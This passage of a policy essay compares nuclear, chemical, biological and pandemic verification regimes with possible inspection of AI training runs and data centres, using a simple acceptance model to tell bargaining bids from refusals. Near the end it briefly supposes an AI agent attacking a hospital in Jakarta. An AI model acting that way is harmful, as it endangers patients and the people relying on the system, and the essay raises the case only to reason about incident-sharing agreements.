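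India kept calling the NPT unfair, so its language can't explain the change. Trade and Washington's wish for a partner against China explain it better. The sovereignty argument did affect domestic politics. Left-wing parties withdrew their support from the government in July 2008, saying the deal would tie India to American policy, but the government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256 and comfortably won the next election. Voters evidently did not punish a leader for letting inspectors in, at least when the leader could show a benefit.

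The deal also protected what India cared about most, its weapons programme, by leaving military facilities closed to inspectors. The same approach to AI would open commercial data centres to inspectors but keep military ones closed, so a state could hide a training run in a military data centre, the risk described earlier.

### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and began admitting inspectors in 1992. Their measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

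Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and explain the events. When North Korea gave notice, it cited American military exercises and alleged bias by the IAEA. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, after the United States promised not to threaten it with force and to respect its sovereignty.

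Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let inspectors monitor them in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that it had to give only the one day of notice remaining from its 1993 announcement. It tested a bomb in 2006, and it is still expanding its enrichment capacity.

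Assurances about sovereignty and material benefits secured eight years of partial inspection, more than one would expect from a state that simply refused it. They did not remove the wish for a bomb, and security concerns best explain the outcome. The case also complicates the argument that an easy exit discourages cheating. Members could leave on three months' notice, yet Iraq and North Korea both broke their safeguards agreements while still members, presumably because leaving would have drawn attention before they were ready. A state that leaves also keeps its skills and equipment. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a member built large data centres under the agreement's protection and then withdrew.

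### Iran

Iran bases its sovereignty argument on the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not mention enrichment, but Iran has long insisted that the right includes it. Western governments have generally disagreed. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

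On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In Iran's parliament, 221 of the 223 members present then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* reports. The law's stated aim was to support Iran's "inherent rights" under the NPT, especially enrichment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog*. A spokesman for the Guardian Council, which vets legislation, said the suspension would ensure respect for "national sovereignty and territorial integrity", The New Arab reports.

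The law still let inspectors enter if Iran's Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that the sites were secure, according to Iran Daily's *Pezeshkian enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA*. By November 2025, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, IAEA (2025) reports. Then the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

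Iran's ambassador to the agency made a different argument from the one in Tehran. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) claims that Iran has suspended nothing and can't perform its obligations while under threat. Najafi relies on the treaty law rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental changes of circumstances, and points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors away, and that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

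The ambassador's position is hard to reconcile with a law that ordered the government to "immediately suspend all cooperation". Iranian officials seem to have justified the refusal at home by appealing to sovereignty and abroad by appealing to necessity, as we would expect if interests determine whether states accept constraints.

By late 2026 the dispute was no closer to a settlement. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the last known stockpile as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stockpile since the 2025 attacks. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. On 23 November the head of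 a parliamentary committee said that several bills to leave the NPT were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО*, 2026).

Security explains most of Iran's refusal. Inspectors who located the uranium stockpile might also reveal its position to an attacker, and the Associated Press reports that Iran protested against an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Iran may equally be hiding the uranium to use in negotiations or in a weapon. Presenting the refusal as a defence of sovereignty probably made it more popular, but Iran had used much the same language about enrichment while it was applying the protocol.

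An AI inspectorate would face a version of this problem. An attacker could use a list of a country's largest data centres to choose targets, so a government that expects an attack will hesitate to provide one, even if the inspectorate protects commercial secrets well.

### Inspections between the superpowers

The Soviet Union spent decades dismissing on-site inspection as espionage. In 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which it and the United States destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, 2,692 in total. Each side could watch the other destroy its missiles and could inspect the other's former bases at short notice. For thirteen years, up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Magna in Utah, and up to 30 Americans lived beside one at Votkinsk in Russia, to check what left the plants.

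The new Soviet leadership is the best rival explanation for the change. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Reciprocity made the inspections easier to defend, because Moscow gained the same rights it gave.

The United States had asked for the right to inspect suspect sites almost anywhere, but unexpectedly became much less keen once Soviet negotiators seemed ready to agree. Intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants, so the final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. A government can demand intrusive inspection partly because it expects the other side to refuse, which is a reason to discount enthusiastic proposals for AI inspection until a rival accepts them.

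New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

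Russia had accepted these inspections for nine years without giving up its views on sovereignty. Its complaint resembles Iran's, since both governments found inspectors unacceptable once they linked them with people attacking their country. The United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by the INF Treaty, gave six months' notice, and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections based on equal rights can evidently continue despite considerable suspicion, but only while both governments want the agreement.

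### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors track scarce material. Making bomb material takes large plants or reactors, and a stolen kilogram shows up as a shortfall in the records. A model's weights are harder to track because someone can copy them without removing the original. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, and inspectors can at least count them. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

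Safeguards also largely exempt the states with the most dangerous technology. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civil plants to offer for inspection. A similar AI agreement would send inspectors to Japan and Brazil but leave the leading American and Chinese laboratories alone, which would revive the complaint about discrimination without containing the main risk. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are therefore a better guide to capability limits than the NPT. But because those two countries had thousands of warheads each, a little cheating would have changed nothing important, whereas it could matter a great deal in AI, where the lead is perhaps seven months.

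Private ownership only partly sets AI apart from the nuclear case. The Magna plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, which had to accept Soviet inspectors at its gates because the US government had signed a treaty. However, Hercules made missiles for one customer, the US government, and lost little if foreigners counted them. An AI company serves millions of customers from the same machines that inspectors would want to examine, and its most valuable secrets may be in the training run. It can also lobby against a treaty or move some of its work abroad. But AI companies want foreign markets, and access to those markets could be as strong an incentive for them as access to uranium was for India.

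## What disputes over biological weapons and pathogen sharing show

Germs are harder to account for than uranium, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone. In this respect, AI models are more like germs than uranium. Governments have fought over who may inspect laboratories and who may have virus samples. The United States refused to let international inspectors into its biological facilities and named no terms on which it would have agreed. Indonesia withheld flu viruses from the rest of the world but said what it wanted in return, and after four years it got part of it.

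### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It allows members to keep the same germs for vaccines and defensive research, so whether a stock of anthrax is legal depends on its size and purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

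The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit one another's sites. Russian officials toured Pfizer plants in the United States, but the visits stopped after a few years of argument over what each side could see.

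In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add checks on compliance. By spring 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages.

1. Each state would declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories and certain other sites, such as some vaccine plants.
2. A new international organisation would visit some of the declared sites at random. The host would largely decide what the visitors saw.
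3. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the organisation could ask questions and, if necessary, arrange a visit.
4. A member could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, and the organisation's executive council would vote on requests to enter a site.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not help. The Bush administration gave three main reasons. Visits could reveal what American biodefence was preparing for and where it was weak, and they could expose drug companies' secrets. They also would not catch cheats, because a government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it off the declaration or clean it before anyone arrived.

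The security worry was real. That September the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a plan to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. This work was defensive in the government's view, but would have been awkward to explain to inspectors. The commercial worry was weaker, because the host would have controlled inspectors' access during routine visits.

The protections for secrets strengthened the third objection, because each limit on what visitors could see made them less likely to notice a violation. In the acceptance condition used earlier, these limits reduced the loss from accepting (E and S) but also reduced the confidence that others would comply (p). The administration could complain that the protocol was both too intrusive and too weak, and it was probably right that no small amendment would fix both problems.

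Sovereignty was not one of the three main reasons. The administration did distrust international institutions, and it had turned against the Kyoto Protocol on climate change a few months earlier. But under President Clinton, several American agencies had already disliked the inspection proposals. The United States thus refused inspections without relying much on arguments about sovereignty, and a government with a leading AI company would have the same reasons to refuse outside evaluation.

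This was a refusal rather than a hard bargain, because the United States did not ask for anything in return for accepting routine inspection. In November 2001 President Bush proposed other measures, such as national laws against biological weapons and a better UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. None would have sent inspectors to American laboratories regularly. In December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year.

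Because the United States refused the protocol, other governments never had to decide whether to sign it. China and Iran, among others, wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and Russia had separate disputes over definitions. Some of these governments might also have refused.

In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. It works by consensus, so one government can block any result. The United States had ended the earlier talks, but in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that it would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the working group on 7 December 2026, the convention still had no way to verify compliance, no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism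 for cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

### Why states accepted chemical inspectors

Many of the same governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have also made thousands of routine visits to commercial plants that handle chemicals of concern.

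On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if 31 of its 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote against it within 12 hours.

Managed access protects the host's secrets by regulating what inspectors see on site. The host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter, while inspectors watch vehicles leaving. Inside, the host may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computers. It may also restrict chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present, or let inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If the host keeps them out of a room, it must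 make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there.

An AI agreement could borrow much of this inspection system. The sealed replay of training runs described earlier already works like a test that detects nerve agent without revealing a plant's recipe. But the timetable would work poorly for AI, because five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry, and a host could erase a model or send it over a network long before then. Watching the site's gates would not prevent either, so an AI inspectorate would need records that the host could not alter.

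No member state has used its right to request a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused other members of breaking the convention. If an inspection found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and might expose the spies who provided the tip. It could also expect a challenge in return. The right may still deter some cheating, but the longer it goes unused, the more unusual and hostile a first request would seem.

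The American Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, but Congress reserved more control than the treaty allows. The implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. A government can therefore agree to a strict inspection system and take back part of its consent in national law, which a count of ratifications would not show.

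Several differences help to explain why states accepted this treaty and the BWC protocol failed.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Tonnes of agent, munitions and suitable plants | Small cultures that a laboratory can destroy and regrow |
| Lawful work that looks the same | Much of it in large plants with measurable flows | Vaccine and defence research with the same germs |
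| American industry | Chemical companies helped to design the inspections and supported the treaty | Drug companies opposed random visits |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in some chemicals with members | Almost none |
| Military value of what states gave up | Low for the United States, which had already decided to destroy its stocks | No acknowledged weapons, but secret defence research to protect |

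The United States joined the chemical weapons treaty but rejected the biological weapons protocol, even though the treaty required states to give up at least as much authority. The treaty included a right to demand entry anywhere, while the protocol's visits were less intrusive. If the loss of sovereignty alone had decided the matter, the United States should have been more willing to accept the protocol. Different presidents made the two decisions, which weakens the comparison, but the benefits, the secrets at stake and the consequences of refusal all favored joining the chemical treaty. American chemical companies, for example, feared losing up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out of it.

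Training a frontier AI model requires large sites, which inspectors could monitor much as they monitor chemical plants. A finished model is more like a germ culture, because it is small and easy to hide or copy. A limit on training might therefore be easier to inspect than a ban on possessing certain models, even if governments found it harder to accept for economic reasons. Tests for dangerous capabilities also resemble biodefence, since evaluators have to learn how to do what they want to prevent.

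### Indonesia's price for its viruses

For about 50 years, countries sent flu samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the virus was changing and gave suitable strains to vaccine companies. Nobody paid for the samples, and the countries that provided them had no special claim on the vaccines.

Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007. It had more human deaths from the virus than any other country, and had learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. Rich countries had contracts for the first doses of vaccine in a pandemic, and Indonesians might get none. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over viruses found on Indonesian territory. The claim drew on the 1992 Convention on Biological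 Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their genetic resources, although its drafters were thinking mainly of plants and animals that countries wanted to preserve.

Critics replied that viruses cross borders and that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. They also cited the International Health Regulations, binding rules under which governments must tell WHO within 24 hours about outbreaks that might become international emergencies. The regulations require governments to share public health information but do not expressly require them to share samples, so Indonesia had a reasonable legal defence.

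Supari also suggested that the United States might turn the samples into weapons. Supplying vaccine would not have settled that fear, but Indonesia's main complaint had a practical remedy. It wanted control over how companies used its viruses and a fair share of what they made from them. Other developing countries supported it, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened their case because rich countries had reserved most of the early vaccine.

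In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework at the World Health Assembly. Countries agreed to send samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential quickly to WHO's network. In exchange, vaccine companies that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of their vaccine output during a pandemic, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, and licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run.

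The framework is not a treaty, but its contracts with companies are legally binding and gave Indonesia and other states practical benefits. Its preamble also gave Indonesia recognition of states' sovereign right over their biological resources. The change of minister after Supari left office in 2009 may also have made agreement easier.

The framework has raised money from companies, which WHO has spent on laboratories, surveillance and preparation in poorer countries. Contributions from 2012 to 2025 would total roughly $390 million if companies had paid in full. WHO has also signed contracts with most of the large flu vaccine makers, but no flu pandemic has yet tested whether they would deliver, or whether governments would let the doses leave the country. The framework did nothing for poorer countries during COVID-19, because it covers only influenza. It also left largely open what companies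 owe if they work from a virus's genetic sequence and never receive a physical sample.

Indonesia's claim to sovereignty therefore eventually led to more sharing, under new rules. This is good evidence that sovereignty framing need not end in refusal. But for four years scientists received few samples from the country with the most H5N1 deaths, and it was lucky that the virus did not start spreading easily between people during that time.

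### The Pandemic Agreement's protective clauses

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend this kind of bargain to other diseases through the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Article 22 denies WHO any authority to direct national laws or policies, and specifically rules out orders to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns (The World and Japan Database, 2025).

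The agreement protects sovereignty in many other ways. The resolution and preamble published with it reaffirm states' sovereignty in public health and their rights over biological resources (WHO, 2025). After two years in the agreement, a member can leave with a year's notice. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing, and the committee that will oversee compliance can only make non-binding recommendations. By the measure of delegation used earlier, member states would give up very little authority.

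Slovakia had insisted on a vote, which took place in committee the day before. The result was 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. Third World Network's *WHO* (2025) adds that 46 countries were absent. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not take part.

States abstained for different reasons. Poland had not finished its domestic review. Iran wanted stronger commitments on access to medicines and technology, so in its view the text required too little of other states. Bulgaria disliked the process for negotiating the annex. Slovakia, Italy and Russia cited sovereignty. Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, claimed that the agreement "violates the principle of sovereignty of the member states", according to The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025). Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries,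 notes that Slovakia had raised none of its concerns during the years of negotiation.

Italy explained its abstention by stressing the need to reaffirm states' sovereignty in addressing public health matters, which the preamble already does in almost the same words. Either the clause did not satisfy Italy, or Italy had other reasons to abstain and found sovereignty the easiest one to give.

Hungary is the best candidate for an objector that the clauses won over. Its government was close to President Trump, many of whose supporters called the agreement a power grab. Yet Cullinan (2025) reports in *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support* that Hungary welcomed the agreement and stressed that it did not infringe sovereignty. Hungary could cite the clauses to support that position, but nothing on the public record shows that it would have voted differently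 without them. A proper test would need a state that had earlier threatened to refuse the agreement.

The clauses may have had smaller effects. They perhaps persuaded some states to abstain rather than vote against the agreement, and they gave ministers who already supported it an answer to critics at home. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) links the sovereignty debate to false online claims that WHO wanted to take control from governments. A clause can correct such a claim only for people who read and trust the text, which excludes many of those who believed the claim.

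### Rejecting powers that WHO did not have

The clearest evidence that such wording can fail comes from the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members amended by consensus in June 2024. The amendments created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help governments carry out the rules. Governments dropped an early proposal to remove the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, so the amended regulations still treat those recommendations as advice. They also still recognise states' sovereign right to make their own health laws.

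Members had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which would bind any country that did nothing. The United States rejected them on 18 July. The US health department (HHS) claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., added that the country could cooperate without "ceding away America's treasured sovereignty". Italy rejected them in a letter dated the same day, 9colonne reports. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that WHO cannot impose lockdowns or vaccination and that each country decides whether to follow its advice, according to Okaz.

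Some of the American objections did not depend on mistaking the recommendations for binding ones. In a joint statement published by HHS, Kennedy and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also complained of vague wording, digital health documents and WHO's vulnerability to Chinese influence. But accepting the amendments would have required little money and exposed few military secrets, so if interests explain the refusal, they must be political ones, such as pleasing voters who were angry about pandemic restrictions. People who think sovereignty framing causes refusal can fairly count this as one of their best cases.

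The United States had held almost the opposite position three years earlier. In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed stricter rules on reporting outbreaks, partly because it thought China had been slow to share information about COVID-19. The change of president explains the reversal better than the text does, as was also true of the AI summit declarations.

US membership of WHO ended on 22 January 2026, when the administration published HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026). The administration still wanted information about foreign outbreaks, and from late 2025 it negotiated health agreements with individual African governments, offering aid and asking for health data and pathogen samples. It therefore objected to an international body having a role in US decisions, but not to asking other states to share data and samples with it.

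### The unfinished exchange

No state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The main text already sets some terms of the exchange. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10% of production and provide the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

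Governments missed their first deadline for agreeing on the pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries want the country that provides a pathogen to keep control of samples and raw data, which others would access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and allow more flexible access. Both proposals include binding contracts and would give each sample an identifier to trace its use.

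States disagree about when benefit-sharing obligations should begin. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mostly African countries and members of the Group for Equity, an alliance of mainly developing countries, submitted draft standard contracts. These would link access to samples with benefit sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that this could burden researchers who never make a product, slow their work and encourage them to get samples elsewhere.

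In September Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity, whose members include China, India and Brazil. Some diplomats had called the group's approach transactional, and Indonesia answered that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). A few days earlier, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that ideological polarisation over access could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

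The September round ended without consensus, although Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, describes a calm atmosphere and some convergence. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that in November Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex negotiations. After the November round, governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

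Claims of sovereignty over pathogens have so far won developing countries a 20% target on paper. They have also delayed the whole agreement, including the parts on surveillance and prevention that few governments dispute. When a sovereignty claim is an opening bid and the other side rejects the terms, the result may look much like a refusal.

### Which AI disputes are bids

A bid differs from a refusal in what would change the government's mind. Suppose that the other parties offer a state a payment T, in money, technology or guaranteed supplies, for accepting a constraint. With the same symbols as before, it accepts if

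$$pB - E - S + T > 0.$$

A state that would lose 10 units by accepting will agree if the others offer slightly more than 10, but a state that would lose 60 needs more than 60, and perhaps nobody will offer that much. Both may describe their position as a defence of sovereignty, so a negotiator has to tell them apart by asking for terms or making an offer. The answer may still mislead, because a government that never intends to accept can keep raising its demands.

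| AI dispute | What the government wants | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Middle powers and frontier AI | Guaranteed access, possibly in return for safety commitments | A bid |
| Europe and the Fable block | Equal treatment with American users | A bid |
| China and a cap on training | Perhaps relief from chip controls, though it has made no such public offer | Unclear |
| Russia in the Security Council | National control, with decisions by consensus | A refusal |
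| The United States and global AI governance | No international body with a say over American AI | A refusal, except in bilateral deals |

The middle powers' position is closest to Indonesia's. They depend on a product that foreign companies make, fear that they will be last to get it, and may have something to offer in return. But most of them have less leverage than Indonesia, which had virus samples that vaccine makers could not easily get elsewhere. A country with no advanced AI industry may have only a modest market or some useful data to offer.

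Incident reports could give such countries more to trade. If an AI agent attacks a hospital in Jakarta, the hospital's records may show a weakness that the developer and other governments need to know about. Countries could agree to share such records quickly in return for early access to fixes and defensive AI. They could also copy two features of WHO's flu framework by binding companies directly through contracts and settling the terms before an emergency. But governments that treat warnings as something to trade may withhold them while they negotiate, and an AI attack could spread in hours. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring a short warning immediately and applying the exchange only to the detailed records.

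The American position looks more like the country's positions on the BWC protocol and the health regulations. Another sentence affirming national sovereignty would probably change little, because Washington has already rejected texts that contained several. It might respond to stronger evidence that inspections work, better protection for secrets, or a penalty for staying out like the one American chemical companies faced in 1997. If it rejected an agreement that included all three and gave no international body any power over the United States, security or commercial concerns could not easily explain the refusal.
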